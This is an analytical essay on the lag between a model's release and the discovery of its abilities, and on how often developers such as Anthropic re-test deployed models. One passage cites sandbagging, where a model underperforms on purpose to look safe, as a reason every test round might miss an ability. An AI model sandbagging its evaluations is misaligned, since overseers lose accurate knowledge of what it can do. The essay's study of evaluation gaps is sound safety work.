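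This version assumes that lags have the same distribution in every year, which is the point in question. *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) provides tests for whether some other factor shifts the lags. With a large enough dataset, a researcher could use the release year as that factor, but twenty-one hand-picked cases are too few.

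### How many people were looking?

The number of possible testers grew enormously. In July 2020, *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* reported that OpenAI was gradually giving access to selected people who had asked to join a private trial. The company wanted outside developers to help it explore what GPT-3 could do. Flowrite, a maker of email-writing software, cites a ZDNet report from late August of tens of thousands of applications for access. The number admitted must have been smaller, but no reliable count seems to be public. OpenAI also reported tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme, which started with very few researchers.

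Later figures are firmer. OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported tens of thousands of developers and more than 300 applications using GPT-3 in March 2021. The developer count was still in the tens of thousands when OpenAI dropped its waiting list that November. Two years later, Gizmodo's *Biggest Moments From OpenAI’s DevDay* reported that chief executive Sam Altman had announced two million developers and 100 million weekly users at the company's first developer conference. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) and Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) give the figures from later conferences.

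| Date | Developers | Weekly ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Tens of thousands | None, as ChatGPT opened in November 2022 |
| November 2023 | 2 million | 100 million |
| October 2025 | 4 million | More than 800 million |
| September 2026 | No new figure | 1.2 billion |

OpenAI (2025) describes the four million as developers who "have built with OpenAI", so the figure may include people who have since stopped. Traffic through its API grew faster than the number of developers, from about 300 million tokens a minute in 2023 to six billion in 2025, but long automated jobs can produce a lot of text that nobody studies.

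The number of papers on prompting would be a better measure of expert attention, but a count by date is hard to find. The closest source is Gringras and Salahshoor's collection of 18,574 papers, which covers only applied fields.

None of these figures measures how many people tested the models. Most people use ChatGPT for help with tasks like writing a letter or doing homework, while many of those admitted to GPT-3's trial in 2020 had joined to see what the model could do. Attention also shifts to each new model when it comes out, so if people miss an ability in a model's first few months, they may be less likely to discover it later, even while the total number of users grows.

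### What more testers can speed up

In the simplest model of discovery, testers work independently, and each has the same small chance *q* of finding a given ability in a month. With *N* testers, the average wait is about 1/(*Nq*) months. Ten times as many testers would therefore cut the average wait to a tenth, whether the ability is easy or hard to find.

Real testers differ in what they are likely to find. A new ChatGPT user will mostly type the kinds of request that earlier users typed, which adds attempts at abilities that are easy to find. Finding others, such as GPT-4's ability to attack websites, required specialists. If the number of ordinary users grew tenfold while the number of such specialists only doubled, the average wait for an ability that any user might stumble on would fall from one month to three days, while the wait for one that only the specialists could find would fall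 from 20 months to ten.

Some of the lag, such as the time Staab and colleagues needed to label their profiles, does not depend on how many people are testing the models. Having more people testing makes it more likely that someone will think of looking for an ability early, but it does little to speed up the work that follows.

More testers can even make the recorded lags longer. Suppose a model has ten easy abilities that take two months to find on average and ten rare ones that take 200 months, and researchers record discoveries for 24 months after release. Testers find all the easy abilities and about one of the rare ones, and the mean recorded lag is 3.0 months. If testers find every ability ten times as fast, they find the easy ones within days, but they also find about seven of the rare ones, whose lags average almost ten months. The mean recorded lag rises to 4.1 months, although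 no ability takes longer to find.

Equal follow-up does not correct this, because both records already cover the same 24 months. The improvement appears instead in the share of abilities found, which rises from about 11 in 20 to 17 in 20. Calculating that share requires a list of abilities fixed in advance, which nobody has for the real models. The slight rise in the median time before an ability is first shown is therefore not evidence that testers have become slower. It could partly reflect specialists finding abilities that nobody would have found in 2020.

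### Old techniques and new training

Lags might have shortened not only because more people tested the models, but also because testers now bring techniques and test questions from earlier models to each new release, whereas they started from nothing with GPT-3. For example, Berman's search for Claude 3.5 Sonnet built on Greenblatt's for GPT-4o.

A shared technique shortens the lag only if somebody applies it. Most of Medprompt's parts already existed when OpenAI released GPT-4, but up to eight months passed before Nori and colleagues combined them. Kojima's experiment is not evidence either way. Its lag was longer for davinci than for text-davinci-002 only because davinci was older.

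Developers now also draw out some of a model's abilities themselves. Many use reinforcement learning to train their models to reason at length and use tools, so the models do by default what users had to work to get from GPT-3. In METR's experiment, OpenAI's further training raised the success rate of GPT-4 agents far more than METR's scaffolds did, which suggests that such training can matter a great deal. But abilities that a developer reports at launch don't count as cases, so better training keeps cases out of the table, probably the easy ones first, and leaves the difficult ones.

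A better dataset could test these explanations, because they lead to different predictions. If the number of testers matters most, lags should be shorter in popular models than in obscure ones of the same age and type. If shared techniques matter most, the gains should be largest on tasks where a known method applies, and abilities that need a new idea should take as long to find as before. If developers' training matters most, lags should shrink more for finished chat models than for base models, which haven't had that training. The 21 cases can't separate these explanations because all three changes happened together. Also, none of the models is a reasoning model of the kind developers began to release in late 2024, so developers' training could hardly have had its full effect on them.

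### Is more ability going unused than before?

In 2025, people working on AI safety argued about a closely related question, whether the gap between what models can do and what users get out of them had grown since GPT-4. They called this gap an elicitation overhang.

Those who saw a large and neglected gap between what models can do and what people know they can do started from GPT-3, most of whose known abilities were discovered after its release. They argued that companies now move to the next model before anyone has understood the last one, and spend far more on building stronger models than on studying old ones. They expected that in three years people will know how to do much more with today's models, just as people now know how to do more with the models of three years ago. They rejected the objection that critics cannot name the missing abilities, because nobody could have named them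 in 2020 either. In their view, the gap may have narrowed where the easy improvements are used up, but people still underestimate it and so overestimate the safety of systems that passed their tests.

The main reply was that the gap had shrunk or stayed about the same. Reinforcement learning had already brought out much of the easily accessible ability, at least on tasks like those used in training. Models might well perform below their potential on messier tasks, where success is hard to check. Testers could still put a rough ceiling on that potential by assuming that a model could do as well on those tasks as on the ones it was trained for. Using vast amounts of computing when running a model might match the performance of models six to twelve months away, but would be too expensive to be practical. People who made this argument did allow an important exception, which was that a determined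 effort could plausibly get much more help with biological weapons out of existing models. That would make models with public weights more dangerous than they seem.

Others in the debate doubted that scaffolds could do much more. In their experience, models failed on unfamiliar code because they reasoned badly, and the wording of the prompt mattered little. One participant reported that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, with only a command line, and 74% with a fuller scaffold. An opposing argument was that the methods used to bring out abilities will presumably fail for sufficiently advanced systems, and that this may happen gradually, with no obvious sign that testers are missing more than before.

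The most useful contribution was a proposal to settle the matter by asking whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people drew out all their abilities. If they could, much of the apparent progress between generations would be ability that earlier models already had. The answer may differ by task. The case for a shrinking gap is strongest in coding and mathematics, where training can reward correct answers, and weakest where neither developers nor testers can easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

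Even if people agreed on the size of the overhang, that would not give the discovery lag, because the overhang is a gap in performance and the lag is a length of time. People might close a large gap in a week or leave a small one unnoticed for years.

### The ARC-AGI results of 2026

Later ARC puzzle results bear on both questions. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the grid puzzles, redesigned so that brute-force searches through programs would work less well. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports a score of 72.9% on its semi-private puzzles, at $38.99 per puzzle. The best single models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, had scored 54.2% and 54.0%. Land, an independent researcher, trained no model of his own. His system works as follows:

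1. Existing models produce up to 29 candidate answers. Some reason in words, some work from an image of the puzzle and some write code. The software stops early if enough candidates agree.
2. Three judge models each receive all the candidates with their full reasoning and choose the two most likely answers.
3. A judge's first choice gets two points and its second choice one. The system submits the two answers with the most points.

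The judges matter because the most common answer to a hard puzzle is often wrong. On the public puzzles, whose logs Land could examine, this procedure solved seven more test items than a majority vote among the same candidates, for 13% of the total cost.

Land assembled the final system in December 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and his paper is dated 3 February 2026, so the lag was less than two months. He had developed the main ideas on earlier models during the autumn and carried them over to the new release. Not all older techniques carried over, however. Greenblatt and Berman had both relied on having the model revise its programs, but Land found that repeated revision and rigid prompt templates made the candidates too similar and lowered the score.

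The gain of almost 19 points is evidence that people could still get considerably more out of the newest models on puzzles with clear right answers, but it doesn't show that older models could have matched newer ones. The score came from a combination of models from different companies, so it can't be attributed to any one of them. Both leading models could already solve more than half of the puzzles, so Land improved a known ability rather than discovering an unknown one.

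#### Two settings

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player must work out by trying things. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, traced much of the problem to ARC Prize's test scaffold. After every move, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves.

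OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with "compaction", which summarises a long history instead of deleting its beginning. With no change to the model's weights, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, and had trained the model to work with them.

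The case supports both sides of the dispute. Ordinary users of those products already benefited from the settings, which fits the view that developers' training has closed most of the gap. But people who relied on the published score did not get that benefit. A low score on a public test can thus understate an ability that millions of people are using, and an argument that the model lacks the ability would rest on that score.

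#### GPT-6 Astra on launch day

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for two scaffolds on the same day. The Standard one is the same for every company's models, and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the best scores as 62.7% with the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapter. It also lists results for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons:

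| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The article criticises the widespread comparison, which TNW had itself repeated, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score was measured with the adapter and Sol's with the Standard scaffold, so the difference reflects both progress between models and a change in the test.

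Both scores appeared on launch day, so the discovery lag for the higher one is zero. OpenAI had worked out the settings on an earlier model five weeks before, and ARC Prize could apply them to Astra immediately. If ARC Prize had run only its Standard scaffold and somebody had tried the adapter the following spring, the recorded lag would have been half a year, even though the model's ability was the same. The zero applies only to this kind of game and this pair of settings, so it can't be used to estimate the lag for abilities that nobody thought to test that day.

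Astra also did some of the elicitation work itself. ARC Prize ran it in a third scaffold that let it execute its own code, and Astra wrote separate tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. In 2024, Greenblatt had to design such a search by hand. If models increasingly build their own tools, testers may need less skill to see what a model can do, as long as they let it run code.

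Claude Opus 5 may have had a longer lag on the same games. ARC Prize published a score of 30.16% for it on 24 July. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, later claimed 99.95% with its own scaffold. Its post calls Astra OpenAI's latest model, so it probably appeared more than five weeks after the official score. The claim is unverified, and outsiders can usually run only the public games, and a developer can adjust a scaffold to those in advance. If the claim holds up, the official test missed most of the model's ability at these games, and an outside team found it more than a month later.

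## How often should a released model be tested again?

A developer that tests a model only before release depends on outsiders to find whatever those tests missed. Several companies have therefore promised to keep testing afterwards. Anthropic's promises are the best documented, partly because the company has changed them twice and explained why.

### Anthropic's changing interval

Anthropic (2023) set a three-month interval in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect that September. The policy sorts models into safety levels by how much harm they could do, and higher levels require stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to test for the dangerous abilities of the next level at that interval, and also after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better training methods). The three-month tests were meant to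 catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, which can make a model more capable after its main training has ended.

According to *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* (2024), Anthropic re-tested its most capable model every three months, so older models fell outside the schedule even if people still used them.

In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the interval between tests to six months. It had finished its latest round three days late, and said staff had used the extra days to improve their elicitation. A longer interval would avoid rushed work. In the same account, Anthropic admitted that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N sampling (drawing several answers and keeping the best one). GPT-3 users had been getting that model to reason step by step four years earlier. Anthropic nevertheless considered the risk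 of substantial under-elicitation low.

Critics found that hard to believe. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that the tests had indeed significantly under-elicited the model's abilities, but that the model was so far below the danger thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across. This argument supports the conclusion despite the weak tests, but only while the model remains far below the thresholds.

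Critics also objected to the new wording, which said Anthropic would "routinely" check whether a full assessment was due. They wanted a clear promise of a full assessment at least every six months, which the employee thought the policy already contained. One participant in the discussion defended the change because it seemed to set when a round of tests starts. The old rule had implied a deadline for finishing the round, which is awkward when nobody knows how long thorough tests will take. Another critic accepted a six-month interval for the time being, but not for models close to being dangerous.

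Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls for a full assessment when six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods have accumulated. Anthropic uses calendar time only because it has no better measure of how much the methods have improved. Calendar time is an imperfect substitute, since elicitation may improve slowly for half a year and then quickly for a week.

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this rule with Risk Reports published every three to six months. Under the July 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the reports cover every publicly deployed model and present test results and other evidence about each one. But the timing rule does not require new tests of a model that an earlier report covered, so Anthropic could meet it by reviewing old results.

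A report also needs to be complete only up to a date that may be 30 days before publication, so an ability found just after that date could take about seven months to appear in a report. Anthropic promises extra analyses between reports for some new models, such as a public release that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, but not when someone discovers a better way to use an old model.

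The main criticism of the reports concerns who checks them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, welcome the added openness but object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic answers that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews, so it is treating them as an experiment. Williams and Freund reply that committing to work with such organisations would help create them. In April 2026 Anthropic went a little further by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request an external review.

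### Other companies and the law

Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of tests, including tests after deployment, among the features such policies share. But the commitments can be quite loose. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page describes protocols to detect dangerous levels of ability "throughout the model lifecycle", which includes the years after release. People outside the company cannot tell from this when the next test is due.

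Governments have also begun to set dates for reporting. California's SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for Safety and Security Reports. Williams and Freund find the contents of Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with both. Such reports help find abilities that earlier tests missed only if someone runs new tests for them.

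### Two schedules and the dated cases

The 21 dated cases allow a rough comparison of testing every three months and every six months, assuming the developer also tests each model on its release day. The table shows how many repeat tests would have taken place before outsiders found the ability, and how long after their discovery the next test would have been. Where a lag is uncertain, the table uses the highest possible value.

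| Ability and model | Lag (months) | Repeat tests before discovery, 3-month schedule | Wait for next test (months) | Repeat tests before discovery, 6-month schedule | Wait for next test (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Web components, davinci | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, davinci (first showing) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Personal details, GPT-4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
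| Exploiting known flaws, GPT-4 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Recognising an author, Llama 3.1 405B base | 19 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, davinci (measured result) | 20 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If users show an ability on release day, the next test comes a full interval later. The measured result for step-by-step reasoning came at 20 months, so the next test would have followed one month later on the shorter schedule, at 21 months, or four months later on the longer one, at 24 months. Over all 21 first showings, the average wait for the next test is about 1.5 months on the shorter schedule and 3.5 months on the longer one.

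The wait matters if the developer does nothing about an outside discovery until the next round. It would be better to find the ability before outsiders do, and the schedules differ more in how often they allow this. At least one repeat test comes before the first public demonstration for 12 of the 21 abilities if tests are run every three months, and for seven if they are run every six months. If the uncertain lags are as short as the evidence allows, these numbers fall to nine and five.

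In at least nine cases, then, both schedules start too late. Only better tests before release could have put the developer ahead.

Testing only the most capable model further reduces the chances of finding new abilities in older ones. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in November 2022 and GPT-4 about three and a half months later. Researchers took ten months to show that text-davinci-003 could forecast time series, enough time for three quarterly tests. Under a rule like the one Anthropic followed in 2024, OpenAI would have run two of those tests on GPT-4 instead.

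### The chance of finding an ability first

A repeat test can also fail, so its quality matters as well as its timing. Suppose the tests at release missed an ability. The developer tests again every *t* months, and each round finds the ability with probability *d*. The time until outsiders find it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* months, so the chance that they still haven't found it after one interval is

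*q* = e^(−*t*/*m*)

The developer wins the race in the first round if outsiders have not yet found the ability and the test works. The probability of that is *dq*. To win in the second round, the developer must fail once and then succeed, while outsiders find nothing for two intervals, which has the probability *d*(1 − *d*)*q*². Adding up all the rounds gives the chance that the developer is first:

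*P* = *dq* / (1 − (1 − *d*)*q*)

If outsiders take 24 months on average to find an ability, and tests run every six months each have a 30% chance of finding it, then *q* is 0.779 and *P* is 0.234/0.455, or 51%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a mean of 5.8 months, which comes from the curve that fitted the recorded lags. On that curve, people find half of the remaining abilities every four months.

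| Interval | Detection probability | Developer first, mean of 24 months | Developer first, mean of 5.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 30% | 51% | 14% |
| 3 months | 30% | 69% | 31% |
| 6 months | 60% | 68% | 25% |
| 3 months | 60% | 82% | 47% |
| 6 months | 100% | 78% | 35% |
| 3 months | 100% | 88% | 59% |

For the slower abilities, doubling the detection probability *d* helps about as much as testing twice as often. The odds that the developer finds an ability first are *d*/(e^(*t*/*m*) − 1), which is close to *dm*/*t* when the interval *t* between tests is short compared with the outsiders' mean *m*. Doubling *d* doubles the odds exactly, and halving *t* slightly more than doubles them.

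For abilities that outsiders find quickly, testing more often helps more than improving the test. If outsiders take 5.8 months on average to find an ability, even a perfect test every six months gives the developer only a 35% chance of finding it first, because outsiders have usually found it before the first repeat test.

The formula can also be used to judge Anthropic's reason for moving from three months to six. If outsiders take 24 months on average to find a new ability, the longer interval breaks even only if the extra time raises the detection probability from 30% to about 64%. Anthropic published no such estimate, and we can't infer from three days of extra work what three extra months would achieve. A gain that large is conceivable, though, for tests that had left out chain-of-thought prompting, which more than doubled some GPT-3 scores.

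The choice between testing more often and improving each round's chance of detecting a new ability may depend on cost. METR (2024) designed an example testing protocol for a small team with a budget of a few million dollars. If each round costs that much, moving from two rounds a year to four adds several million dollars per model. A developer who could double each round's chance of detection for less should do that first, at least for abilities that outsiders are slow to find.

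### Why repeating the same tests adds little

The formula has a serious flaw because it assumes that the rounds are independent. A model whose weights have not changed will mostly fail the same test for the same reason. If OpenAI had repeated its 2020 multiplication test on GPT-3 every quarter until 2022, using prompts that required an immediate answer, the score would have stayed near 29%, apart from random variation in sampling.

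Suppose the developer improves its methods once after release and then repeats them unchanged. If the first repeat test misses the ability, all the later ones do too, so the developer's chance of finding it before outsiders is *dq*. With a detection probability of 30% and an outsiders' mean of 24 months, this chance is 23% for six-month tests and 26% for three-month tests. The advantage of testing twice as often shrinks from 18 percentage points to three.

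Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists three reasons a model might underperform when testers simply prompt it. It might be averse to harmful tasks, imitate a person instead of using the method that suits it best, or sandbag, which means underperforming on purpose to look safe. Any of these could cause every round of testing to miss the same ability.

A repeat test therefore needs new prompts, new scaffolds or new people. METR's guidelines for elicitation offer a way to look for what an earlier round got wrong. Testers first give the model basic fine-tuning and good tools, then read through its failures on a set of practice tasks and sort them into three kinds:

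- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, or a bug that cuts off the instructions. Testers fix the problem and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Testers try to improve these on the practice tasks but let them stand in the final test.
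- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that may do harm on another. Testers can correct them in the final test, or find a general solution on the practice tasks and accept whatever failures remain.

The distinction would have helped with ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves from long games. This resembles METR's example of a bug that cuts off the instructions. A tester who read the transcripts could have suspected the scaffold before OpenAI published its two settings.

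METR also wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to improve it. This is a better check than having the first team repeat its own work, because a second team is less likely to miss the same things. But METR had not yet used this method for a full evaluation, and it describes the recommendations as informed guesses.

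### Testing when a new technique appears

If new methods are what matters, a developer could re-test its deployed models whenever someone publishes a technique that might reveal more of what the models can do.

In the discussion of *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, one Anthropic employee predicted that the company would run its tests ahead of schedule if it developed a promising new elicitation technique. The prediction was about techniques developed inside the company, but most of the discoveries in the 21 cases came from outside.

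When outsiders discover an ability in the developer's own model, a triggered test can shorten the developer's delay in learning of it from as much as six months to perhaps a few days. The test helps more when a technique first appears on another model, because the developer may be able to try it on its own model before outsiders do. For example, Anthropic could have tried Greenblatt's program search on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the summer of 2024, before Berman published the first result with Claude in December.

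Some techniques, such as most parts of Medprompt and the chess prompt for GPT-4o, are older than the model, so they should be tested on the day of release. Developers could keep a library of such techniques and run all of them on each new model. ARC Prize did this on a small scale when it tested GPT-6 Astra with both scaffolds on launch day.

Triggered tests can miss new techniques, because attackers have no reason to publish their best ones and a useful trick may first appear on a message board that no developer reads. There are also far too many papers on language models to justify a full assessment after each one. Anthropic's first policy would reduce the number of full assessments by letting testers start with a quick, inexpensive test and run the thorough ones only if the model did well on it. But such a test, often a set of multiple-choice questions, may not show an ability that needs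 tools and many steps.

Triggers work best alongside a schedule. Triggered tests cover public techniques quickly, and scheduled rounds give testers a reason to look for techniques that nobody has announced.

### A safety margin for the time between tests

People can discover new techniques between one test and the next, however short the interval. To allow for this, the developer keeps a safety margin by treating the model as somewhat more capable than it appeared in the tests and adding safeguards before the measured score reaches the danger threshold.

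METR recommends a safety margin in its example protocol. The margin has to cover improvements made before the next round of testing, both by the developer and by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they steal the weights. A longer interval between tests therefore requires a larger margin. A developer that tests every six months, for example, has to allow for six months of progress in elicitation.

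After testing Claude 3 Opus in 2024, Anthropic's teams informally estimated how likely the model was to cross their warning lines after three more months of elicitation, with no further pretraining. They gave it about a 30% chance of crossing the line for autonomous abilities, a 30% chance of crossing at least one line for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a 5% chance of crossing a line for cyberattacks. The lines are deliberately set below the level at which the model would be dangerous. If each three-month period carried a fresh 30% chance of crossing a line, the chance over six months would be 51%.

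A reader asked how high such an estimate would have to be before Anthropic treated the line as already crossed. An employee replied that no such rule was needed, because the warning lines had a margin built in, crossing one would force a costly pause, and the estimates were mainly meant to guide research. He added that his own figures partly reflected uncertainty about which tests the next round would use. His answer is reasonable for a model far from real danger. But waiting six months to check after forecasting a 30% chance of a warning within three months relies heavily on the margin being large enough.

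Anthropic's first policy aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute between the level that triggers a warning and the level that is dangerous. Part of this margin was to allow for further training, which could increase effective compute fourfold before the next test and leave a factor of only 1.5 for better elicitation. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, a single new technique could use up the whole sixfold margin, but those estimates are based on ordinary benchmarks, and gains on dangerous tasks could be larger or smaller.

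Anthropic reported in October 2024 that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that current methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

One margin can't suit every task, because added software helped GPT-4o far more on the ARC puzzles than it helped METR's GPT-4 agents. The margin should be widest where an attacker can check thousands of attempts automatically.

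METR suggests learning from mistakes by comparing projected performance with what agents later achieve. If a developer published its projection at each round, outsiders could see after a few rounds whether its margins were usually wide enough. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic already asked testers to forecast how much results would improve by the next round through better elicitation, though it called these forecasts informal and did not yet trust them for judgements about risk.

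### When nobody can recall the weights

Redwood Research describes how to combine margins with repeated tests. A deployment keeps changing because people invent new scaffolds and training methods. Testers can treat it as a series of short periods with fixed conditions, make a cautious estimate for each, and test again as methods advance. They only have to be better than the likely attackers at each moment, not foresee every future technique, and they can read the same published research as the attackers.

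Retesting works only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can then respond to a bad result. Under Anthropic's first policy, if a deployed model turned out to have the dangerous abilities it had been tested for, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly.

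A developer that has published the weights has none of these options. Re-testing may help it warn the public and make better decisions about the next model, but the developer can't recall the current one. Attackers can wait for better methods, and they can fine-tune their copies to remove refusals. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2025 policy that it may be difficult or impossible for a model to pass the required tests of its safeguards once its weights are public.

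The margin at release must therefore cover the whole period in which people might use the copies, not just the months until the next test. An ability that outsiders take 24 months to find on average has a 22% chance of being found within six months and a 92% chance within five years. An ability that takes 20 years on average has only a 2% chance of being found within six months, so a developer with a closed model could almost ignore it between tests. Over five years, however, that chance rises to 22%.

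Open models are also harder to test. A team testing a closed model can stand in for a limited group of attackers over a limited time, but Redwood Research points out that a team testing an open model would have to stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community", including whatever that community invents later.

A developer could reduce the problem by offering a model through its own servers for a year before publishing the weights. According to the curve fitted to the recorded lags, outsiders would find seven eighths of the remaining abilities in that year. But they would find only about 5% of the abilities that take an average of 20 years to discover, and none of those that people can reach only by changing the weights.
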